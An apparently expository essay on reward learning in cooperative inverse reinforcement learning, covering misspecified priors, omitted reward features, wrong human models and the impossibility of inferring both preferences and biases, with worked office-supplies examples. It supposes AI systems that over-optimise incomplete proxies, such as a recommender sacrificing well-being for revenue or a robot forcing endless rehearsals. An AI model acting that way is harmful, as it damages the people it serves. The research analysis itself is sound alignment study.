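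If there is no decoy, the learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of time. If there is one, the learner has some positive probability of settling on it permanently, so expected regret grows in proportion to time. That probability may be very small, but decoys are common, and Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy learner fails in almost all instances of several standard bandit problems. However, the greedy learner succeeds without deliberate experiments when rewards depend linearly on the circumstances as well as the action, and the circumstances are diverse enough. A household robot might benefit in the same way, since an owner who runs out of tea and makes coffee gives it evidence without an experiment.

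Deliberate randomness also prevents permanent failure, but how much reward the learner loses along the way depends on the prior. Thompson sampling, a bandit method, picks each action with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analyse it for two actions and two candidate models. When the prior probability p of the true model is small, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of the order of √(T/p). Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the regret by ten, whereas in the log-odds calculation the same cut only raises the number of observations from three to seven. The difference arises because the learner's actions now determine what evidence it sees. In the hardest case, one action gives the same reward under both models, so picking it doesn't help to distinguish them. A learner that gives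 the true model little probability nearly always picks that action, so the smaller p is, the more slowly it collects the evidence that would correct it.

A modest amount of forced experimentation can lose very little revenue. Harrison and colleagues modify their seller to charge a fixed trial price whenever its belief comes close to 2/3. This caps the total loss however long the selling goes on. With well-chosen settings, the loss over 2,000 customers was about the revenue from four perfectly priced customers. But the seller has to know in advance which belief stops the learning, and this is easy to work out only because there are two hypotheses.

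Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, design a robot that arranges its own experiments. In one example, a person walks through a maze towards a target that the robot doesn't know, and the robot can unlock doors. By opening different doors in different episodes, it sees which routes the person prefers under different layouts. If the person responds optimally, the method keeps every reward function that is consistent with the responses so far, however improbable it seemed at the start, so a confident prior cannot stop the robot from testing it. In random environments and mazes, the robot estimated the reward much better than standard IRL did. However, the method relies on repeated episodes, and the attic can be cleared only once.

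The attic calculation also shows how accurate the prior has to be for a decision like that. If asking a question reduces the reward by c and could prevent a loss of L, the robot asks when the goals under which that loss would occur have a total probability above c/L. With c = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is one in 100, and with L = 100,000 it is one in 100,000. The larger the possible loss, the more a designer can underestimate its probability and still have a robot that asks. The designer still needs to know which acts could be disastrous for somebody, which is real knowledge of human values, but much less than a full reward function contains. This is evidence against the middle reading for any danger that the designer has thought to include in the hypothesis space.

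## A prior that leaves the true reward out

The log-odds rule can correct a bad prior only if that prior gives the true reward parameter θ* a nonzero probability. If P(θ*) = 0, Bayes' rule multiplies zero by the likelihood of the person's actions, so the probability of θ* stays at zero however much the robot observes.

When Θ leaves out the true reward function, the cause is usually that Θ lacks a feature the person cares about, and seldom that the designer excluded the function on purpose. No prior over Θ can then give the true reward function any probability. In the office-supplies game, θ sets only the relative value of paperclips and staples. Suppose a person strongly prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.9, but makes two staples because the paperclip machine on their desk is noisy and a colleague is on the phone. The robot infers that θ is below 1/3 and makes ninety staples in a workshop where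 noise bothers nobody. Those staples are worth 9 to this person, while ninety paperclips would have been worth 81. If the colleague is on the phone every day, the robot sees two staples every day and never discovers its mistake.

### Where the probability goes

The robot's probabilities still have to add up to one, so they collect on hypotheses that are false. Which ones depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts what happens. Let p(a) be the true probability that the person takes action a, and q_θ(a) the probability under hypothesis θ. Then

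D(p‖q_θ) = Σ_a p(a) · log [p(a) / q_θ(a)].

The divergence is zero if the hypothesis predicts the person's behaviour exactly and positive otherwise. With each observation, the log-odds of θ₁ over θ₂ rise on average by D(p‖q_θ₂) − D(p‖q_θ₁), so the odds tend to shift toward the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates in a fixed set of parameter values. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that the posterior concentrates near the members of the prior's support with the smallest divergence from the truth, and extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

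Suppose a person takes action A 60 per cent of the time, and the robot has two hypotheses, which predict 70 per cent and 20 per cent. With natural logarithms, the divergences are

- 0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 for the first,
- 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.382 for the second.

The log-odds therefore move towards the first hypothesis by about 0.359 per observation. Starting from even odds, the expected log-odds correspond to about 1,300 to 1 in its favour after 20 observations and about 1.7 million to 1 after 40. Both hypotheses are false, so the robot's growing confidence in one shows only that it fits the observations better than the other.

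The robot would have little reason to suspect this from the behaviour. In 20 observations it should see A about 12 times, while its favoured hypothesis predicts 14, and chance often produces a gap of that size. The gap would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a discrepancy seriously, after about 84 observations. By then the expected log-odds correspond to odds of more than ten trillion to one in favour of the false hypothesis.

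The robot can even become highly confident in one of two hypotheses that fit equally badly. Berk showed that the posterior need not settle within its final set. If a person takes A half the time and the hypotheses predict 30 and 70 per cent, the divergences are equal. Each A multiplies the odds on the second hypothesis by 7/3 and each other action divides them by 7/3, so the odds wander without limit in both directions. In 100 observations, a surplus of ten actions of one kind is quite ordinary and gives odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. The robot would then be almost certain of one hypothesis, and could later become almost certain of the other even though the person still takes A half the time.

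Applying these theorems to household robots takes some care. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual condition on the prior's support isn't enough for the convergence result. Its main results also assume independent observations from one fixed distribution. A robot doesn't get such data from a person whose situation changes and who reacts to it. The hypothesis that fits best may then depend on which situations the robot sees.

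A more serious problem for CIRL is that the divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, while the person cares about how the robot acts on it. In the noisy office, low values of θ best predict two staples a day, but a robot that acts on them gives this person a ninth of what they could have had.

### When an omission does lasting damage

Leaving something out of a reward function is harmful only in some cases, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot optimises a proxy, a reward function that includes only some of the attributes.

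Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designer puts only those two in the proxy.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7, which uses the whole budget and gives a total of 16. If the system raises the first two evenly and lowers the other two evenly to stay within the budget, the total rises to its maximum of 20 when all four reach 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues. Once revenue and engagement pass 7, the designer is worse off than at the start. At the end, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, for a total of 14.1.

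The loss stops there because, with squared costs, pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources. It can be far worse if the robot can always gain a little on the proxy by letting an omitted attribute fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level under two conditions:

1. For every level of utility, the states that are feasible and at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
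2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on the level of utility in question.

The first condition is also necessary for the guarantee. Without it, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot could optimise fully while utility kept returning to some fixed level. The condition holds under diminishing returns, where the utility from spending one more unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utilities and costs add up across attributes and no attribute ever becomes almost free. The second condition excludes omitted attributes that can get only so bad, such as the tidiness of one shelf.

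The theorem covers every continuous proxy that increases in the attributes it includes, so getting their weights right offers no protection. The same problem affects a CIRL robot whose Θ lacks an attribute, because every θ then ignores that attribute, and so does the average reward R̄ that the robot maximises when it has nothing more to learn. Watching people can help the robot balance revenue and engagement, but it cannot stop the robot from sacrificing well-being to both. Limited capability may protect people, since a system that stopped at any point before revenue and engagement reached 7 would have left the designer better off.

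### Adding more features

The obvious reply is to enlarge Θ until it includes everything the person might care about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots with too few features and too many. In each round, a simulated human orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ that only the human knows. The human usually orders good actions but makes mistakes (β = 1/2 in the form of the human model used above). The robot chooses the θ that makes all the orders so far most probable and takes the best action for that θ, whether or not the human ordered it. Since this maximum-likelihood estimate uses no prior probabilities, the robot's errors in the test come from Θ alone.

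Milli and colleagues compared this robot with one that always obeys. With the correct ten features, it learned to overrule mistaken orders and got more reward than the obedient robot. With superfluous features, it obeyed more often than with the correct ones, but in the long run its advantage over the obedient robot was just as large. With features missing, it obeyed less often than it should have and could get less reward than the obedient robot. They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

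The asymmetry arises because adding a superfluous feature keeps the true reward function in Θ, while omitting a relevant one removes it. A superfluous feature has a true weight of zero, which is one of the weights the robot can learn.

Someone who writes a reward by hand needs to know how much each feature matters, but a designer who puts a feature in Θ only has to suspect that it might matter, because the robot can learn the weight. This answers part of the relocation argument. If the designer is wrong about the weight, the error is the milder kind, which evidence can correct.

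The designer still has to think of the feature. The simulation also makes learning easy because it draws new, independent features for each action in every round, so the orders soon provide information about all the weights. In the office, adding a weight for noise to Θ gives the robot two possible explanations for the staples. The person may prefer staples, or may prefer paperclips and dislike noise. As long as the colleague is always on the phone, the robot has only its prior to choose between these explanations. It can find out which is right only by seeing what the person makes when the office is empty.

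A designer can avoid listing features by choosing a very flexible class of reward functions, such as those a neural network can represent, or by using a universal prior. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, object that even complex models are not guaranteed to cover everything. If the robot instead keeps revising its space of objectives as data arrive, it may overfit to the latest observations. They add that a flexible Θ needs much more, and more varied, data because some wrong hypothesis will usually explain any single action.

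### Leaving room for "none of these"

Another reply is to admit that Θ may be incomplete and give some prior probability to "none of these". Bayes' rule can't update the probability of that hypothesis until the designer specifies how people would act if it were true. The natural choice is to assume that every action would be equally likely.

In the example with hypotheses of 70 and 20 per cent, suppose "none of these" starts with a probability of 1 per cent and predicts A half the time. Its divergence from the true 60 per cent is about 0.020, slightly less than the 0.023 of the best named hypothesis. It will therefore eventually become the most probable hypothesis, but the difference is so small that it needs about 1,600 observations to catch up. If the person took A 65 per cent of the time, the 70 per cent hypothesis would stay ahead, although both named hypotheses would still be false.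 A catch-all of this sort becomes the most probable only when every named hypothesis predicts worse than random guessing.

The designer also has to assign rewards under "none of these". If every action gets a reward of zero under that hypothesis, including it has no effect on the robot's choice. Suppose the robot in the office game has seen two staples and gives "none of these" a probability of 90 per cent. The reward it expects from making ninety staples falls from 75 to 7.5, and the expected rewards of its other options fall by the same factor, so it still makes ninety staples and prefers that to doing nothing.

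To make the robot cautious, the designer has to assume that acting on a wrong Θ does harm. If any large batch has a reward of −100 when none of the hypotheses is true, and doing nothing has a reward of 0, the robot stops once the probability of "none of these" exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The −100 is a judgement of how bad unforeseen harm is likely to be. It is much easier to supply than a complete reward function, but observation can't easily correct it, because a robot that stops doesn't observe the harm it avoided.

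### Noticing a poor fit

A robot can also check whether its best hypothesis is any good, and sometimes this is easy. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) point out in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that if a person does something the robot had considered impossible, the robot's model must be wrong, and they recommend that it then fall back on a safe baseline policy. But the usual noisy human model gives some probability to every action on the designer's list, however foolish, so this check reveals an error only when someone does something that isn't on the list.

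Milli and colleagues devised a test for less obvious cases. Their robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are. For each one, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action itself. An order passes if some θ makes the ordered action the single best one. Suppose the features of three actions are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both others, so a human who orders it has either made a mistake or cares about something that the features leave out. If too many orders fail the check, the robot obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than the unmodified one when features were missing, and as much when none were.

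The test detects only large omissions, though. Suppose there are ten actions and ten features. If the robot knows only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of it can be best, so an order for any of the other eight fails the test. But when nine randomly drawn features describe the ten actions, each action is best for some θ, so a robot that lacks just one feature passes every time.

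Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a test for a real robot arm that learns when people push it. The arm carries a cup, and its model includes some features of its path, such as the distance to the table. If a person pushes the arm away from their body and this also brings the cup closer to the table, an ordinary learner infers that the person wants the cup near the table. Bobu and colleagues point out that existing methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

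Their test assumes that people don't waste effort. From a push u, the robot works out u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. It then estimates how well its hypotheses explain the push as

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. In a simplified version with two dimensions, suppose only the downward part of a push affects the distance to the table. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways gives β̂ = 2 / [2(9.25 − 9)] = 4. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways gives 2 / [2(25 − 9)], or about 0.06, because someone who wanted only to lower the cup would not have pushed so hard to the side. The lower β̂ is, the less the robot learns from the push.

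To find out which values of β̂ to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm to correct a particular feature. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included that feature (p = 0.0017). Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. The arm carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks its model left out the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, the cautious robot had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, their regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991).

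Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding how they wanted it done. This fits the design, since a robot that ignores a misleading push avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

In 2020, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from start to finish. The robot updates a joint belief over θ and β, the reliability parameter in the human model. If the most likely β is low for every θ, no hypothesis explains the demonstration. When 12 people steered the cup clear of a laptop, a feature included in Θ, ten of the demonstrations gave a high β. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from Θ, β was low throughout.

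The test failed when the people started from another position. Some of their paths around their own bodies also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. The noisy office example involved the same mistake of attributing behaviour to a known feature when it had another cause. The test can also raise false alarms. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, whereas the optimal path lowers it immediately. A single demonstration therefore left the robot uncertain about a feature already in its model, though combining all 12 resolved the uncertainty. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a wrong Θ from a wrong human model. Enlarging Θ makes an omission less likely, but they also concede that a more flexible Θ makes misfit harder to detect, so any remaining omission is harder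 to notice.

More recent work on assistance games uses the idea without testing it further. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude moves that are very improbable under every hypothesis from their block-building analysis, such as placing a block far from the others. They expect a robot that saw such a move to lose confidence in its model and choose not to act.

### What the robot does after it notices

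Detecting a poor fit is useful only if the robot has something better to do. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask when it is working jointly with a person. When it is working alone near someone, they say it may discard corrections it can't explain and carry on. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but if someone is pushing the arm away because it is too close to them, the robot goes back to its original path. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys instead. This is safer for the person giving the orders, but it requires someone to give them, and the robot repeats that person's mistakes. In every case, the designer has to choose the threshold for a poor fit and the fallback.

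Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two fallbacks that don't require a complete list of what people value. In one, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy correctly values the included attributes while the omitted ones stay fixed, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But the robot has to preserve many things that nobody has named.

The other is to let the person give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, containing the attributes where an extra unit of resources would currently do the most good. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, an extra unit does the same good whichever attribute it goes to, and the person should switch the system off. This stops the system at the maximum of 20, even though no proxy included more than two attributes.

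Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure yields steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. If the robot may waste resources, the best guarantee is a gain of zero, which the person gets by switching it off immediately. The person must also be able to see what happens to the attributes that the proxy leaves out, and the robot must not obstruct the updates. A standard CIRL game doesn't allow such updates, because Θ stays fixed throughout.

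## The assumed link between human behaviour and reward

A correct prior over reward functions would not protect the robot from a wrong model of the human. In the office game, a robot with a correct prior and the reversed human model did worse than a robot that learned nothing.

### The usual models of human choice

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) states that most IRL algorithms use one of three human models. The strictest is optimality, which assumes that a person always takes an action with the highest long-run reward Q_θ(s, a). Every other action has probability zero, so a single slip permanently rules out the true θ. If an office worker with θ = 0.1 makes two paperclips by accident, the robot concludes that θ is at least 1/2, and it cannot return to 0.1 however many staples the worker makes afterwards.

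Boltzmann rationality, the exponential rule introduced earlier, allows for mistakes. In full, it is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β·Q_θ(s, a′)),

where β is the rationality parameter. For the office worker with θ = 0.1, two staples are worth 1.8, one of each 1.0 and two paperclips 0.2. At β = 1 the model gives these choices probabilities of about 61, 27 and 12 per cent. At β = 5 the worker makes two staples 98 per cent of the time. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and a slip shifts the robot's belief without settling the matter. The remaining model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

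Skalse and Abate work out how far a person can depart from each model before the robot learns the wrong reward function. They assume unlimited data and accept a learned reward function if it has the same optimal policies as the true one. A robot that assumes optimality fails this test if the person departs from optimality at all. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality passes as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, so the mistakes needn't follow the exponential formula. If the learned reward function must also rank all the inferior policies correctly, the second robot can be wrong only about the value of β.

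None of the three models is robust to a mistake about how the world responds to actions or how heavily the person discounts the future. But Skalse and Abate require exact agreement, and they expect small mistakes of this kind to do little harm. Their guarantee also covers only the environment in which the robot watched the person. For example, making two staples is the best choice at the desk for both θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.48, but in the workshop the robot should make ninety staples if θ = 0.1 and fifty of each item if θ = 0.48.

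### Mistakes that repeat

Boltzmann rationality works badly when someone makes the same mistake most of the time. Suppose a worker with θ = 0.9 always makes two staples, out of habit from an old job. At β = 1, that action is about five times as probable under θ = 0.1 as under θ = 0.9, so after five repetitions the odds favour θ = 0.1 by nearly 3,000 to 1. Shah explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that under this model a systematic mistake can only be bad luck that recurs every time, so the robot tends to infer that the person wanted the result.

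Steinhardt and Evans's *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017) gives everyday cases in which preferences are hard to infer from behaviour. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a robot that assumes people know the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk. A person who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a robot that monitors their typing infers that they intend to keep resetting them.

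Steinhardt and Evans also simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the robot has to infer the reward R that she gets for finishing. Since she gains nothing by waiting, a rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After watching Alice wait for six days, a robot that assumes she is noisily rational is very confident that R is less than 1, which would mean the task isn't worth doing. When she does it, the robot attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returns almost to where it started.

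A robot whose model allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that Alice didn't care. People who discount hyperbolically prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but take the single chocolate when day 30 arrives. Adding the right bias to the model solved the problem, but the designer had to know which bias to add.

A model of a person's behaviour may predict well even if it leaves something out. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong scores worse.

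The robot must also know which options the person considered. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper bag. The sum in the Boltzmann formula should then contain only the expensive bag, which has probability 1 under every θ, so the purchase provides no evidence about θ. A robot that includes both bags in the sum infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

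Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a path across a grid containing lava, and measured how much worse a robot did with the wrong list of possible paths than with the right one. The median loss was zero for every type of error. The mean loss was 0.228 for errors like the one with the peanuts, where the robot's list contains everything the person considered and also a better option that they missed. It was 2.059 when the person had also considered paths that weren't on the robot's list. In the worst cases, the person chose the less bad of two poor paths and every alternative on the robot's list was better, so the robot concluded that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

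They suggest making the robot's list too long rather than too short, which makes such reversals less likely. This doesn't help in the shopper's case, where the choice misleads the robot because its list is too long. The averages also come from randomly generated lists, so they don't show how often people's real oversights would cause losses of this size.

People can mislead a robot without making any mistake. A robot that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream should cook vegetables more often if the person likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if the person dislikes the taste and chose them for their health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how harmful it can be to confuse means with ends.

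Their example has three states, which might represent the life of a musician. On each day without a booking, the musician has a 1 in 100 chance of getting one. A booking leads to a day of rehearsal, which the musician dislikes (−1), and then a concert (+20), after which the wait begins again. This cycle yields 19 every 102 days on average, or about 0.19 a day. Suppose a robot notices that the musician is keen to rehearse before a concert, and so assigns rehearsal a reward of 1. It calculates that the normal cycle yields 21 every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while rehearsing forever yields 1 a day. The robot therefore arranges endless rehearsals, and the musician gets −1 a day, the lowest average possible.

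Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, has this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The proof covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an unpleasant means of reaching them is easy to repeat. They also show that a common way of learning rewards, from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, can produce the confusion. If people judge a clip partly by what it will lead to, and each clip lasts one step, the learned reward is the long-run value of the state plus a constant.

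A CIRL robot that uses the Boltzmann formula has some protection against misreading choices made for their later effects, because Q includes future rewards. But the robot's model also has to include the consequences the person expected. If it leaves out the diner's belief that vegetables are healthier, the robot will still infer that the diner likes the taste.

### People who know that a robot is learning

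All these models describe someone acting alone, but in a CIRL game the human has a reason to teach the robot. Theorem 3 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that in some games, if the robot responds optimally to a person who acts as if alone, that person can do better by acting differently.

In the office game, a person acting alone makes two of whichever item they prefer, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this makes ninety staples when it sees two staples, and fifty of each item when it sees one of each. A person who knows how the robot will respond can compare the total value of both rounds. Two staples followed by ninety more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by fifty of each is worth 51. These are equal at θ = 41/92, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, so the person makes one of each when θ is between these two values,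 which is the range given earlier.

The robot's wrong expectation does no harm here, because its responses are also the best responses to a person who teaches. But teaching can change behaviour a lot. In the grid simulation described earlier, someone acting alone went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anything else. A teacher visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had significantly lower regret after being taught. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect experienced users to teach. The right model of the human therefore depends partly on what people believe about the robot.

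A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to choose which mistake to risk. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that one is never worse than the other. Write H₀ for a person who acts as if alone and H₁ for one who teaches, R₀ for the literal robot and R₁ for the pragmatic robot, which expects teaching. For any shared payoff U,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

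The left inequality holds because R₁ is the best reply to H₁. The middle one holds because a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as someone acting alone would. The right one holds because R₀ is the best reply to H₀. A robot that reads a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that reads a literal person as a teacher.

Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, infers a 2/3 probability that grass is forbidden, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain of it. If the person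 was simply walking, the pragmatic robot is overconfident.

They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, which Mark Ho and colleagues had collected. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants, the literal group, earned points only for their own path. The others, the teachers, also earned points for how well a learner did after seeing it. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But even with teachers, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, although not significantly.

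One reason is that people vary. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This variation explains only part of the gap, and they attribute the rest to other, unknown ways people depart from the model. The pragmatic robot that could identify the right shape from one block also depends on the assumption that people follow the model.

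A more accurate human model doesn't necessarily infer people's goals better. Milli and Dragan construct an example with two goals, θ₁ and θ₂, and an ambiguous action that people with either goal take a third of the time. A model with exactly these frequencies makes the observed actions four times as probable as a model in which people with θ₂ take the ambiguous action two thirds of the time. Yet the less accurate model gives the full set of true goals a higher probability, 0.148 against 0.125.

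This happens because both models start from a prior of even odds, although two thirds of the observations come from people with θ₂. The second model's mistake happens to offset the error in the prior. With the correct prior, the accurate model gives 0.148 and the other 0.128. A designer can't judge a human model by its predictions alone, because the model's errors may cancel those in the prior or add to them.

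Milli and Dragan warn that learning objectives from people may replace the problem of specifying an objective with the equally hard or harder problem of specifying the human. This is the relocation argument applied to the human model.

### People who do not know their own reward

Every version of the game so far assumes that the person knows θ. *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* rejects that assumption. In its example, an AI asks someone what they really want. They say money, and confirm it when the AI asks if they are sure. An AI that assumes people know their reward function would then start maximising money. The post suggests that people have only a collection of partial models, with preferences that are clear in ordinary situations and that they simplify when putting them into words. An AI that understood this would ask about cases where money comes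 without what usually accompanies it, such as being rich but unable to buy anything and despised by everyone.

The post concedes that the CIRL assumption is harmless in many circumstances, presumably including the office supplies case. Where the assumption fails, a better likelihood isn't enough to repair the game, because the person may have no θ for their actions to reveal. The true reward function would then result from some process that combines the partial models, and a designer would have to specify that process.

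### Inferring the human model as well

Since people depart from every model in use, a designer might want the robot to infer the human model together with the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that behaviour cannot determine both. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R), which they assume, as a best case, that it already knows perfectly.

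Suppose the office worker always makes two staples. Each row of the table explains this equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | Value of (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) | Choice | Robot's best batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest value | θ = 0.1 | 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 | (0, 2) | 90 staples |
| Takes the lowest value | θ = 0.1, negated | −1.8, −1.0, −0.2 | (0, 2) | 90 paperclips |
| Takes the lowest value | θ = 0.9 | 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 | (0, 2) | 90 paperclips |
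| Always makes two staples | zero everywhere | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 2) | any |

A maximiser with reward R and a minimiser with reward −R behave alike in every situation, so more data can't separate them. Keeping negative rewards out of Θ doesn't help either, because a minimiser with θ = 0.9 also makes two staples. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Using an earlier theorem, Mindermann and Armstrong add that whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Watching the person can't rule out that reward function.

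Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Turning a maximiser of R into a minimiser of −R takes only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple.

The realistic pair does even worse. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and the planner that ignores its input contains little else. A realistic planner must also specify the strength of each bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under a standard simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a description only 20 bits longer is about a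 million times less probable. The universal prior suggested earlier to avoid listing goals would therefore favour absurd explanations if it also had to cover planners.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation. By this they mean beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a suitably contrived language the realistic pair is the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily. Their claim that the realistic pair is more complex than the absurd ones is also only a conjecture. As evidence, they cite the intricacy of biases, disagreement about what is rational, and the fact that nobody has yet found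 a simple theory. The problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, however.

Another objection is that people infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. If so, usable assumptions exist. An earlier version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), discusses a study of simulated agents that moved around a grid of restaurants. The researchers inferred the agents' preferences fairly well by considering just six planners. Some were prone to temptation, some didn't know which restaurants were open, and none was a minimiser. The theorem rules out a robot with no assumptions about planners, but no CIRL robot is like that, because its designer has to supply a human model. The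 theorem therefore supports the premise that the designer must write this model, but it doesn't show how hard that is.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a robot that has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The robot must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, a problem Christiano considers wide open. Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem, since the table already includes their answers.

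Christiano argues that if a robot only has to match an expert, it can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of behaviour is always better. To do better than the expert, the robot needs to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes, and predicting that behaviour accurately doesn't identify them. He doubts that a model of human error would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. But he grants that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains where people are roughly rational. It might work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

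### Learning people's biases

The main reply is that a robot can learn people's biases if it has a little help. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planners who think a few steps ahead, act and then plan again. Their system can infer goals from failed actions as well as optimal ones, but it does so by assuming that people fall short of optimal planning in a particular way.

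*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) was an attempt to assume less about how behaviour relates to reward. Shah and three colleagues used simulated people on small grids to train a neural network as the planner while also learning the reward function. Without further assumptions, the planner and reward function together reproduced the behaviour, but the learned reward function was arbitrary, and optimising it earned about zero true reward on average, as one would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's result.

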